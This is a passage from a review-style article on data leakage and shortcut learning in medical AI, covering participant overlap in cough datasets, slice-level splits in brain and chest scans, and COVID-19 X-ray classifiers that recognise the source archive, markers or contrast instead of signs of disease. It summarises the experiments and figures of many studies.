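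In a reply with the same title, Coppock and colleagues wrote that a lack of published evidence did not justify letting participants appear in more than one set. They argued that a network could probably infer who was coughing, because recordings contain more than the cough. They had seen scores rise when participants overlapped, and they cited Han's figures of 0.65 and 0.84. They accepted positive and negative samples from one person as long as all of them stayed in the same set.

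Both groups therefore wanted the same split. Han's experiment is weaker evidence than Coppock and colleagues implied, because the input also included recordings of each participant reading a sentence aloud, and the model may have recognised people by their speech. But Perez-Espinosa and colleagues applied a stricter test than leakage requires. To exploit overlap in Virufy, a model only has to match a cough to others from the same person among 16 people, and it can also use the background noise.

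Other research suggests that identifying people by their coughs is feasible. In *Whosecough*, which predates the exchange, Whitehill and Patel noted that models trained only on speech had done reasonably well at verifying who produced a forced cough. *TripletCough* (2022) presents a method for identifying and verifying coughers from smartphone recordings. *Acoustic cues for person identification using cough sounds* (2025) puts the accuracy of most recent work at around 80–90% and uses a dataset of 19 people. These results support Coppock and colleagues where a dataset has few participants, but they do not show that a cough would identify someone in a database of thousands.

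A speech experiment suggests that sharing recordings between training and test sets may inflate scores more than sharing speakers. For *Introducing the COVID-19 YouTube (COVYT) speech dataset* (2023), Triantafyllopoulos, Semertzidou and colleagues collected 185 online videos of 65 public figures, each filmed both with and without an infection, and cut them into 10,413 utterances. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.98 on whole videos when they split the utterances at random. The AUC was 0.82 when they kept all of a speaker's videos in the same set, and 0.80 when they allowed speakers to overlap but kept each video in one set. They concluded that much of the inflation came from having parts of the same recording, with the same room and microphone, in both the training and test sets.

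Most speakers had one video per condition, so a speaker in both the training and test sets usually had opposite labels in the two, and recognising the voice would mislead the model. The AUC of 0.80 therefore suggests that this model relied little on voices. It does not show how much recognising voices would help in a dataset where each person's label stays the same.

### Slices from the same scan

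Brain MRI gives a clearer measure of how well a network can score by recognising people. In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021), Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues trained three networks to distinguish patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people. For five-fold cross-validation, they either split the slices at random or kept each person's slices in the same fold. On 200 people from an Alzheimer's dataset, one network scored 94% with the slice-level split and 66% with the subject-level split. The table gives the range across the three networks.

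| Data | People | Slice-level split | Subject-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's | 200 | 94–99% | 66–69% |
| Alzheimer's, small samples | 34 | 99% | 54–57% |
| Alzheimer's scans with random labels | 200 | 94–96% | 49–53% |
| Parkinson's, public data | 200 | 94–96% | 47–48% |
| Parkinson's, one clinic | 34 | 93–98% | 43–54% |

For the random-label test, Yagis and colleagues assigned each person a random diagnosis, so the scans contained no information about it. All of a person's slices had the same label, so a network could beat 50% accuracy only by recognising the person. When slices were split at random between training and test sets, the networks still reached about 95%. Accuracy of 95% on slices therefore does not by itself show that a network has learned anything about a disease.

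The gap was largest in the smaller datasets, which are common in medicine. Better training might narrow it, since Yagis and colleagues' networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but generalised poorly. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 44 published studies. Accuracies were 66–90% where the researchers had confirmed a subject-level split, and 95–99% where the risk of leakage was high. The studies used different data and methods, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

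In *More slices, less truth*, Glavaški and Velicki (2022) trained a network to identify patients from heart MRI slices, using data from 45 people, and it was wrong on 1.5% of slices. When the task was instead to classify slices into four disease groups, the error was 2% if slices from the same patients appeared in both the training and test sets, and 47% if the patients were different. The 47% is a rough figure because that test included only four patients.

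Altaf, Islam and Akhtar (2021), in *Resetting the baseline*, repeated an earlier COVID-19 study of 746 chest CT images that had reported up to 96.2% accuracy with random splits. They kept the training settings but sorted the images by file name, cut the list into five blocks, and held out one block at a time. The best of 14 networks then reached 75.9%, and every network lost 14 to 26 percentage points. Images with similar names probably often came from the same patient or article, so the blocks would have kept many of them together. But Altaf and colleagues did not split by patient, and some of the loss may reflect differences between the sources in each block.

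Ivchenko (2026), in *CTSCAN*, used data that included case numbers. The task was to outline diseased areas in 10,423 chest CT slices from 89 cases, and a random split of the slices put all 89 cases in both the training and test sets. The overlap between the network's outlines and the reference outlines, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.67 with that split and 0.21 when the two sets shared no cases. A second type of network fell from 0.71 to 0.25. The test set with no shared cases held only ten cases, but Ivchenko repeated each training run with three random seeds, and the drop is too large to be explained by chance in training. Outlining is a different task from diagnosis, so the size of the drop may not carry over to diagnosis.

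### What a participant-level split requires

A participant-level split requires a code for each person on all of that person's samples. The code need not identify the person, but it must stay the same across follow-up visits. Researchers then assign each person, with all of their samples, to the training, validation or test set. Cross-validation must also hold out whole people, so Maleki's test would have left out all of one person's coughs at a time.

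Researchers should also report the number of people in each set and calculate confidence intervals with the person, rather than the sample, as the unit. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues calculated such intervals for their single-utterance results by repeatedly drawing speakers at random and then drawing utterances from each speaker. For their main results, they took a majority vote of the model's answers on all the utterances in a video.

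Splitting the data by person is easy when a dataset includes participant codes. For *PredatorNet*, a 2026 Alzheimer's model, the researchers grouped MRI slices by the dataset's Participant_ID field and then divided the participants. Ivchenko recovered case numbers from the slice file names. But many public collections have neither participant codes nor case numbers. Coppock and colleagues list COUGHVID among the datasets that do not record identities, so someone who submitted two coughs there looks like two people. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease*, a 2026 review, warns that public image collections may lack the information needed to separate subjects.

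Patient codes can also fail when researchers merge archives, because each archive numbers its patients separately. In *Synergistic fusion of a multilevel visual transformer in CNN*, a 2026 study of 5,471 COVID-19 and normal CT scans from 2,789 patients in three public archives, the researchers split the data by patient and compared the archives' metadata to look for duplicates. This check cannot link a patient's records if the details differ between archives or an archive has removed them.

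Hospital scanners save images in DICOM format, which stores a patient number alongside the picture. Converting the slices to PNG or JPEG for sharing usually discards this number. Unless the uploader puts a patient code in the file names or supplies a separate list, people who download the images cannot tell which slices come from the same patient, so they cannot keep them in the same split.

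## Chest images whose source gives away the label

If the COVID-19 X-rays come from one archive and the negatives from another, a network can label new patients correctly by recognising the archive. Removing copies and splitting by patient do not prevent this.

### A model that recognises only the archive

If every positive image comes from archive A and every negative image from archive B, a model that looks only for signs of archive A labels every test image correctly, with 100% accuracy and an AUC of 1. If a single hospital then uses the model on images that all share the same look, every patient gets the same score. Every infected patient ties with every uninfected one, and the AUC is 0.5 because it counts a tie as half. *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) compares this to a radiologist who sorts X-rays by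 the year of the image, which is easier than reading the lungs when all the negatives predate 2020.

Mixing the archives a little does not help much. If 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives come from archive A, the rule "from A means infected" has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Its accuracy is therefore also 90%, which is about what many published models reported.

More generally, let *p* be the share of positives from archive A and *q* the share of negatives. The rule flags an infected person with probability *p* and clears an uninfected one with probability 1 − *q*, so its UAR is (1 + *p* − *q*)/2. Its AUC is the same, because a random positive scores above a random negative with probability *p*(1 − *q*), the two tie with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and AUC counts a tie as half a win. The rule performs at chance only if *p* equals *q*.

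A network trained on the 90/10 dataset may ignore the lungs even if they contain useful information. Suppose a real sign of disease in the lungs gives the right answer for 75% of images in each class, whichever archive they come from. The presence of that sign multiplies the odds of infection by 3 (0.75/0.25), while coming from archive A multiplies them by 9 (0.9/0.1). The most accurate yes-or-no prediction therefore follows the archive even when the lung sign disagrees, and using the lung sign as well doesn't raise accuracy above 90%.

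When an archive contains both classes, researchers can test whether a model relies on the image source by scoring it on that archive alone. A model that recognises only the archive would have an AUC of 0.5. In the worst case, each archive contains only one class, so researchers can't run this test.

### Where the cues come from

Some cues come from the patients, such as their age. According to Ben Ahmed and colleagues, the COVID-19 patients in studies that used the Guangzhou children as negatives were over 40 on average. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* excluded children because its youngest COVID-19 patient was 20. COVIDx included children, and *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) reports that nearly all of their X-rays came from a single source.

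The direction of the X-ray beam also varies with the patient's condition. A patient who can stand usually faces the detector, and the beam passes from back to front. When a patient is too ill to stand, the beam passes from front to back, often with the patient in bed. In these images the heart is further from the detector and looks larger. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2022) points out that people with severe COVID-19 typically have front-to-back images, so beam direction can be a proxy for severity.

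The sickest patients need a portable X-ray machine, which takes poorer images. Arias-Garzón and colleagues describe how this difference in image quality can separate the classes even within one hospital, if COVID-19 patients are in intensive care and the controls can walk to the ordinary machine. Cables and breathing tubes can also separate the classes. Such cues may predict infection in that hospital, but they only reflect what staff already knew when they sent for the portable machine.

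Other cues are printed on the image. Hospitals add dates, letters marking left and right, and labels such as "AP Portable", in fonts and positions that vary by hospital. DeGrave and colleagues, cited by Huang and colleagues, found that models relied on the left and right markers. *The pitfalls of using open data* describes less obvious, disk-shaped markers that appear consistently on the COVID-19 X-rays from Actualmed, one of the collections inside COVIDx.

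X-rays taken from publications carry additional cues. Journals crop and shrink them to fit a page, and authors draw arrows on them. Ben Ahmed and colleagues add that many published images have three colour channels, although an X-ray needs only one. Arias-Garzón and colleagues show a bluish and a yellowish X-ray from Cohen's collection.

Sharpness and contrast are the hardest cues to see. Hospital files usually store thousands of shades of grey, while an ordinary picture file stores 256, so whoever converts the file has to decide which shades to keep distinct. Different choices give different contrast. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again blurs it. An X-ray's appearance also depends on the type and age of the machine, the manufacturer's software and the hospital's imaging protocol, according to *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues,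 2023).

### Replacing the children with adults

*Data Leakage in Applied ML* (Malik, 2024) describes a student research project that reproduced *Identification of COVID-19 samples from chest X-ray images*, a study that sorted images into COVID-19, pneumonia and normal. The COVID-19 images came from adults and the other two classes from children. Malik's version, based on VGG-19, reached 92% accuracy. To test how much the children's X-rays mattered, Malik repeated the method with X-rays of adults in all three classes, and accuracy fell to 51%.

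The original study had 260 COVID-19 images and 300 in each of the other classes, so always choosing one of the larger classes would be right about 35% of the time. The retrained model did better but was wrong about half the time.

Age may not account for the whole 41-point fall. It can separate COVID-19 from the other classes, but not normal from pneumonia, because both of those sets came from children. A model that used only age would get all 260 COVID-19 images right and about half of the other 600, or 65% overall. To reach 92%, the model must also have learned to tell normal from pneumonia in the children's images. That may have been harder in the new data, which also came from different archives. The experiment shows that the 92% depended on the original mix of data, but it does not measure the effect of age alone.

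### Classifying X-rays with the lungs hidden

If a network can still label an X-ray with the lungs blacked out, the rest of the image must contain clues to the label. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested this on Cohen's collection, which then had 144 frontal images, and three older archives: the NIH's ChestX-ray8, the Guangzhou children's X-rays and CheXpert, from Stanford's hospital. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels, painted a black square over the centre, and trained AlexNet, an early image network, to identify which archive the image came from. Most papers took all their COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection, so a network could label those images correctly just by recognising the collection.

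With a 300-pixel-wide square, which covers about 69% of a square image, the AUC for telling Cohen's images from the NIH's was 0.93, and it was 0.99 against each of the other two archives. Maguolo and Nanni then tried to remove two obvious cues by evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions. With a 240-pixel square, the AUCs were still 0.92 for the NIH, 0.96 for CheXpert and 0.97 for the children's images.

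With the largest square, the network named the right archive for only 88 of Cohen's 144 images. The AUCs were high because it rarely mistook an image from the other archives for one of Cohen's. Maguolo and Nanni suggest that the images in each older archive share a common look, while Cohen's do not because doctors all over the world contributed them. A model could therefore score well by learning what the negatives look like and labelling everything else COVID-19. Consistent with this, the networks labelled nearly all test images as COVID-19 when Maguolo and Nanni left one older archive out of training.

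The square left the outer edges of the lungs visible in some images. Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) hid the lungs more precisely in *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, using a segmentation network to mark the lung pixels. They made four altered versions of COVIDx and trained five networks on each, from scratch or from ImageNet weights. The table gives the results for one of the networks, COVID-Net CXR4-A.

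| What the network saw | Accuracy | Sensitivity to COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 91.3% | 89% |
| Lungs only | 90.3% | 91% |
| Rectangles around the lungs only | 89.7% | 89% |
| Everything except the lungs | 91.3% | 94% |
| Everything except rectangles around the lungs | 86.3% | 92% |

The accuracies are plain averages over the three classes, so guessing would give 33%. Removing the lungs from the images did not lower the network's accuracy. Accuracy fell by five points when rectangles also hid the outline of the lungs, which suggests that their shape contained some information. The test set had only 100 COVID-19 images, so the differences in sensitivity could be due to chance.

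These experiments show that the background is enough to predict the label, but not that a network trained on full images uses it, because the researchers trained a new network for each version. The "lungs only" row does not rule out shortcut learning, since cues such as contrast are also present inside the lungs.

Del Tejo Catalá, Salvador Igual and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*, varied how much of each image was visible. In one experiment, they started with only the lungs and gradually added background. If the background held no information about the label, the score should have stayed level. In the other, they started with the whole image and gradually removed the lungs, which should have lowered the AUC to 0.5.

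Both experiments used three pneumonia datasets from before the pandemic. With the lungs completely hidden, the AUC was 0.88 on PadChest, 0.79 on the RSNA images and 0.74 on CheXpert. Adding background raised the AUC on PadChest and, less strongly, on the RSNA images. It made no difference on CheXpert, so the cues there were probably spread over the whole image.

The PadChest result matters most for COVID-19 models, because all its images came from one Spanish hospital and the researchers used only back-to-front views. Mixed archives and differences in projection therefore cannot explain its AUC of 0.88. The researchers suggest that hospitals may use different devices for patients who are likely to be ill. Some of the model's performance may also reflect real illness, since a sick person's posture or tubes can be visible outside the lungs, so an AUC of 0.5 may be too strict a standard.

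Blacking out the lungs can itself introduce a cue to the diagnosis, the shape of the blacked-out area. Pneumonia blurs the edge of the lung, so a segmentation network may draw worse outlines for sick patients. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues repeated the PadChest experiment with rectangles instead of outlines and found no significant difference. Equalising the contrast did not change the results either.

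One experiment combined 424 COVID-19 images from Cohen's collection with 4,878 controls from CheXpert to build the kind of dataset that COVID-19 researchers were using. Adding background did not raise the network's score, and hiding the lungs barely lowered it. The network could apparently tell the two collections apart from almost any part of the image.

### Detectives for sharpness and contrast

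Blacking out parts of an image shows where the information is, but not what it is. Zhang and colleagues devised a test for two cues, sharpness and contrast. They randomly divided 46,894 normal X-rays from a Boston emergency department into two groups, changed the sharpness of every image in one group, and trained networks to tell the groups apart. None of the X-rays showed disease, so the networks could only learn the difference in sharpness. They trained a second set of networks on contrast in the same way. They call these networks "shortcut detectives".

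The shortcut-detecting classifiers were each tested twice on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. The infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months, so the classifiers should not have been able to separate them, and their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. When the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one class, the classifiers separated the classes perfectly.

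Zhang and colleagues next applied the detectives to four COVID-19 datasets without further training. An AUC well above or below 0.5 means the cue differs between the classes.

| Dataset | Sharpness detective (AUC) | Contrast detective (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| UW Health (Wisconsin) | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| BIMCV (Valencian Region) | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC (several US institutions) | 0.45 | 0.53 |

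In COVIDx, a network that had learned nothing about COVID-19 gave a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one 84% of the time, using sharpness alone. The AUCs in the other datasets differ from 0.5 by no more than in the first exam, where the same type of network had an AUC of 0.56 for sharpness. Medical professionals compiled those three datasets from hospital records, while COVIDx combined image files that other people had already converted.

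The 0.84 shows that a model could use sharpness as a shortcut, but it does not establish that any particular model did. Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary COVID-19 model on COVIDx, which had an AUC of 1.00 on the COVIDx test set but scored far lower on the other datasets. A shortcut would produce this drop, though other flaws in COVIDx could have contributed. The detectives also cannot rule out cues they have not learned, such as projection or text.

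### Predicting the label from the file

Other tests discard the anatomy. Del Tejo Catalá and colleagues counted the pixels of each shade in an image, ignoring their positions. In PadChest and the RSNA images, grouping images by their background shades produced clusters of mostly pneumonia cases or mostly controls. For images whose background is hard to isolate, *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) proposes tests that scramble or transform the image.

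An even simpler test uses only the image's dimensions, without opening the image. Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026), in *Label leakage through file headers*, trained a small classifier on the width, height, total pixels and width-to-height ratio of each file in public mammography datasets. They decided to stop and investigate any dataset where such a classifier had an AUC above 0.60.

In KAU-BCMD, a dataset from King Abdulaziz University, the four numbers separated normal mammograms from suspicious ones with an average AUC of 0.979. No suspicious image had the same dimensions as any normal one. Resizing every image to 224 × 224 pixels, a routine step before training, removed this difference, but four measures of sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that the two classes had been exported differently and that resizing could not undo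 this.

Their second example, the Chinese Mammography Database, is a partly mixed dataset with two parts. The second part contains 753 of the 1,316 malignant cases (*p* = 0.572) and 12 of the 556 benign ones (*q* = 0.022). For a model that knows only which part a case came from, the formula for partly mixed datasets predicts an AUC of (1 + 0.572 − 0.022)/2 = 0.775, and Toufah and colleagues measured 0.775.

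Using only the first part removed this cue, and the tests on dimensions and texture then scored below 0.60. But the serial number in the patient code still predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.99, because the list had long runs of patients with the same diagnosis. Although an image network has no access to the serial number, it could still benefit from this ordering if, for example, the hospital had changed its machine partway through the list. The researchers did not check for this. They conclude that passing their tests does not prove that a dataset is clean.

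COVID-19 datasets may have the same problem. A reader commenting on SciProfiles' *Multi-Channel Based Image Processing Scheme for Pneumonia Identification* (2022) reports that the normal and pneumonia images in the Guangzhou children's archive have completely different sizes. The comment gives no figures, so it is weak evidence. If the reader is right, the size difference might help explain how Malik's first model told the children's normal and pneumonia images apart.

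### Cutting out the lungs as a remedy

Segmenting the lungs before training removes background that can give away the label, including text and markers in the corners, the parts of a child's body outside the chest, and cables that do not cross the lungs. It removes more than cropping the top 8% of the image, as the COVID-Net team did.

Models usually score lower after the lungs are segmented. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, compared three ways of preparing more than 79,500 X-rays. Segmenting the lungs gave the worst results, with an average recall of 87.4%, but they still preferred this method because its predictions were the easiest to explain.

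Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, found that the best F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.94 on full images to 0.83 on segmented ones. They suspect that networks trained on full images had been using the "AP Portable" label, and heatmaps of the regions that influenced the predictions highlighted the upper corners, where such text usually appears. Some of the fall may be due to lost anatomy, because the segmentation left out the part of the lung that overlaps the heart.

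Teixeira and colleagues tested whether segmentation had removed the signs of an image's source. They trained networks to identify the collection each image came from, and segmentation lowered the average F1 score from 0.93 to 0.78. The score was still 0.91 for the RSNA images, which supplied most of the normal cases, so a network could still recognise most of the negatives from the lungs alone.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues used a weaker form of the remedy, cropping each image to a rectangle around the lungs, and used raw hospital images instead of pictures from journals. Their best model still had an AUC of 0.997 on held-out images from the same sources, which they considered suspiciously high for a task experts find difficult. When they trained on one archive per class, the model had an AUC of 1.00 on those archives but failed on others.

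Several cues can remain inside the lung region. Lung shape and rib spacing differ between children and adults, and the projection affects how much of the lungs the heart covers. Tubes and cables may cross the chest, and arrows in journal figures often point at the diseased area. Zhang and colleagues explain that sharpness and contrast are the hardest cues to remove because the signs of disease are also differences in brightness and texture. A filter strong enough to make images from two archives look alike might also erase the faint haze of an early infection. Zhang and colleagues propose standardising sharpness and contrast but did not test this.

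Collecting images of both classes from the same hospitals over the same months avoids much of the problem. The Henry Ford data were collected this way, and researchers who examined them found almost no difference in sharpness or contrast between the classes. Infected and uninfected patients would still need to be matched on projection and type of machine, because hospitals use portable machines for the sickest patients.

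## Tests on images from other hospitals

A model that labels X-rays by recognising which archive they came from should do badly on images from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Many developers never ran that test. *Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Lung Disease Detection*, a 2026 review, lists accuracies of 92–97% for image models and notes that all of them came from Kaggle X-ray collections or single-centre CT datasets. Researchers who tested COVID-19 models on images from other hospitals found that scores fell sharply, and some designed their experiments to find out why.

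### DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's two datasets

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built their first dataset in the usual way and tried to improve on that method in their second.

| Dataset | COVID-19 images | Negative images |
|---|---|---|
| I | Cohen collection: 408 X-rays, 262 people | ChestX-ray14: 112,120 X-rays, 30,805 people |
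| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+: 1,596 X-rays, 1,015 people | PadChest: 96,270 X-rays, 63,939 people |

The same research team published the positive and negative images in Dataset II, and both sets came from the same part of Spain. But the positives came from several hospitals in 2020 and the negatives from one hospital before the pandemic, so each source still contained only one class. DeGrave and colleagues call this worst-case confounding.

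They used DenseNet-121, which other COVID-19 teams had chosen, and started from ImageNet weights. The network had 15 outputs, one for COVID-19 and one for each of the 14 disease labels in ChestX-ray14. They left out X-rays of patients lying down and split the data by patient.

Pedrosa, Aresta and colleagues (2022) report in *Assessing clinical applicability of COVID-19 detection in chest radiography with deep learning* that the network trained on Dataset I had an AUC of 0.992 on held-out images and 0.76 on external ones. DeGrave and colleagues describe this as losing half of the model's predictive performance (the margin above the chance level of 0.5 fell from 0.49 to 0.26). They had expected Dataset II to contain fewer shortcuts, but the network trained on it also did well on held-out images from Dataset II and poorly on Dataset I.

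The team tested several other possible causes of the drop. Very flexible networks may be more prone to learning confounders, so they tried AlexNet and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of 1,024 features from a frozen network. The drop was no smaller with either. Replacing the 15 outputs with a simpler single-label scheme also did not reduce the drop.

The labels might also have meant different things in the two datasets. Most of Cohen's images come from publications, which tend to show visible disease, while the Spanish labels are based on laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had clear lungs. The drop remained, however, when DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

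Janizek and colleagues trained hundreds of models with small variations for the journal version of their study, published in 2021, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek told the magazine that changing the architecture had a limited effect, but changing the data had a very large one.

### Which cues the network used

Saliency maps show which pixels most influenced a model's output. DeGrave and colleagues made theirs by gradually turning COVID-negative X-rays from the training set into the image under study and adding up how much each pixel changed the output along the way. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the arrows found only in Cohen's images, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely check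 those regions for COVID-19, and the regions' appearance varies with posture and beam direction.

A saliency map does not show what change to an image would reverse the model's prediction, so the team trained a CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate images. One network turns negative X-rays into images that look like the positives, and the other does the reverse. Each trains against another network, which is trained to distinguish translated images from real ones. Training also requires that translating an image there and back return the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

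The translating networks made the lungs more opaque when they turned a negative image into a positive one, and clearer when they did the reverse. Opacity is a real sign of COVID-19, so the datasets contained some useful signal. The networks also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. When DeGrave and colleagues gave the translated images to the original classifiers, the classifiers reliably assigned them to the new class. This shows that the translation changed most of the features the classifiers relied on, but not how much they relied on the lungs and how much on the markers.

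Swapping the markers between X-rays by hand isolates their effect. In an example pair, the positive X-ray's marker raised the negative one's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million. The negative X-ray's marker divided the positive one's odds by about 280. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their *p*-values imply that no random patch lowered the positive image's score as much, and only four raised the negative image's score more.

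They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they usually appear in the COVID-19 images, and the model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. Because these figures come from individual images, they show that a marker or a shoulder can outweigh everything else in an X-ray, but not how much such cues affect predictions on average.

### COVIDx models on hospital data from Leeds

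Harkness, Hall and colleagues, in *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, retrained three published models on COVIDx to sort X-rays into COVID-19, other pneumonia and no pneumonia. They tested the retrained models on COVIDx, on a mix of two other public archives, and on 1,369 X-rays from Leeds Teaching Hospitals in England.

| Model | Accuracy on COVIDx | Other public archives | Leeds |
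|---|---|---|---|
| DarkCovidNet | 88% | 43% | 45% |
| CoroNet | 88% | 35% | 22% |
| COVID-Net | 86% | 38% | 44% |

Since 611 of the Leeds X-rays came from COVID-19 patients, a program that always answered "COVID-19" would have been right 45% of the time, as often as the best of the three models. The models' recall in Leeds, averaged over the classes, was 46%, 30% and 39%, compared with 33% for guessing. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School mentions evidence that several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it on patients or only for research.

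Besides shortcuts, another likely cause is that COVIDx defines its classes differently. Harkness and colleagues traced 4,305 of its "pneumonia" X-rays back to the archive they came from, where only 264 (6%) were originally labelled pneumonia. The others showed fluid around the lungs, emphysema, masses and other conditions. The "normal" class excluded every abnormal X-ray, while the no-pneumonia class in the outside public test set included many other lung diseases. The models therefore learned an easier task than the one they faced in the external tests.

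### Reversing the sources of the two classes

Dhont and colleagues showed that networks were recognising the source of the images. They built one dataset, BIMCV, from the Spanish hospital archive, using positive and negative patients from the same hospitals and weeks, each with a PCR result from the day of the X-ray. Their second dataset was COVIDxB8, a version of COVIDx whose negatives all came from the RSNA contest images and whose positives came from five other collections. They then made two hybrids by swapping the classes, one with Spanish positives and COVIDx negatives and the other with COVIDx positives and Spanish negatives.

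They trained four standard networks on each dataset and also tested a COVID-Net already trained on COVIDx. Each test set had 300 images per class. The table gives the range across networks for precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and sensitivity.

| Training data | Test data | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMCV | BIMCV | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| BIMCV | COVIDxB8 | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |
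| COVIDxB8 | COVIDxB8 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.77–0.87 |
| COVIDxB8 | BIMCV | 0.55–0.61 | 0.41–0.55 |
| BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | Same mix | 0.94–0.98 | 0.98–1.00 |
| BIMCV positives, COVIDx negatives | Reversed mix | 0.30–0.44 | 0.42–0.80 |
| COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | Same mix | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–0.94 |
| COVIDx positives, BIMCV negatives | Reversed mix | 0.10–0.32 | 0.04–0.08 |

On the reversed mixes, the networks did worse than guessing. When the classes are equal in size, the false alarm rate is *s*(1 − *r*)/*r*, where *s* is the sensitivity and *r* is the precision. By this formula, networks trained with Spanish X-rays only as positives flagged 95% to 100% of the uninfected Spanish patients. Networks trained with them only as negatives missed at least 92% of the infected Spanish patients.

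The networks' errors on the COVIDx images in the reversed mixes were less extreme. That fits the same explanation, because the COVIDx positives and negatives came from collections the networks had not been trained on. Noisier labels or patients who are harder to diagnose could push a score down towards chance, but they would not make a network classify nearly every uninfected person from one archive as infected.

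Dhont and colleagues resized every image and applied histogram equalisation, which spreads the shades of grey evenly, to make the archives look alike. They then blacked out everything outside the lungs before training. This masking hardly changed the scores of the COVIDx-trained networks, so the researchers attribute the bias to overall differences in pixel values, such as contrast and noise, rather than to text or symbols.

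They judge that networks of this kind detect less than 70% of infections when the data come from one reliable source and the background is hidden. The networks are less useful for screening than this figure suggests. When the researchers required 90% sensitivity, precision in the cross-dataset tests was 0.51–0.58, compared with 0.50 from flagging everyone. They note that the Spanish data probably include mild cases with no visible signs, which they consider realistic. PCR also misses some infections, so a few of the negative labels may be wrong.

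### Training on both classes from the same hospitals

Collecting both classes from the same hospitals gave much steadier scores, even in much larger tests. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (Zhang, Tie and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on X-rays taken at five Henry Ford hospitals between March and September 2020. It was tested on October patients from the same hospitals and on three outside datasets. In Zhang and colleagues' study of shortcut detectives, members of the same team later compared a Henry Ford model with one trained on COVIDx. The table gives the AUCs from both studies.

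| Training data | Internal test | UW Health | BIMCV | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford, 2023 study | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Henry Ford, 2022 study | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Henry Ford, 2022 study, 100 patients | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

On outside data, the COVIDx model did worse than models trained on 100 Henry Ford patients, although COVIDx had nearly 30,000 training images. The comparison is not exact because the 2022 test sets were somewhat easier, but the gap is large. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, which describes a tool for checking X-ray collections, also warns that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning.

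An AUC near 0.8 is modest. With one fixed threshold, the 2022 model detected 45–52% of the infected patients and correctly classified 91–95% of the uninfected patients as negative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models cannot diagnose COVID-19 on their own, though they might help radiologists decide which images to read first.

### Why a good external score can mislead

A shortcut can work at the second hospital too. Suppose 80% of infected patients and 30% of uninfected patients at both hospitals have front-to-back X-rays. By the formula for partly mixed archives, a model that detects only the beam direction has an AUC of (1 + 0.8 − 0.3)/2 = 0.75 at each hospital. The external test would show no drop in AUC, even though the model uses no signs of COVID-19.

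DeGrave and colleagues found that networks trained to predict a patient's sex or the beam direction still worked on the other dataset. Differences in patient positioning also carried over. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues showed that a network can predict age, sex and body mass index from a single X-ray with an AUC of at least 0.90. If any of these traits is related to infection in the same way at two hospitals, a model can use it to predict infection at both.

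From this, DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. Half of the performance disappeared in the external test, and shortcuts that also work on the external images may account for part of the rest. The second step is plausible, but they did not measure how much those shortcuts contributed. A network's ability to predict sex at both hospitals does not show that a COVID-19 classifier used sex.

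The same doubt applies to the Henry Ford model, though some of it can be settled. Zhang and colleagues list the number of men in each class, and those counts imply that a model using only a patient's sex would have an AUC of at most about 0.55 on any of their test sets. Average ages differed by four years or less between the classes. But Zhang and colleagues do not give the beam direction, which is probably the more useful cue. Dhont and colleagues' Spanish-trained networks scored about the same on both datasets, yet saliency maps showed that they often drew on regions outside the lungs.

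### Why a poor external score can mislead

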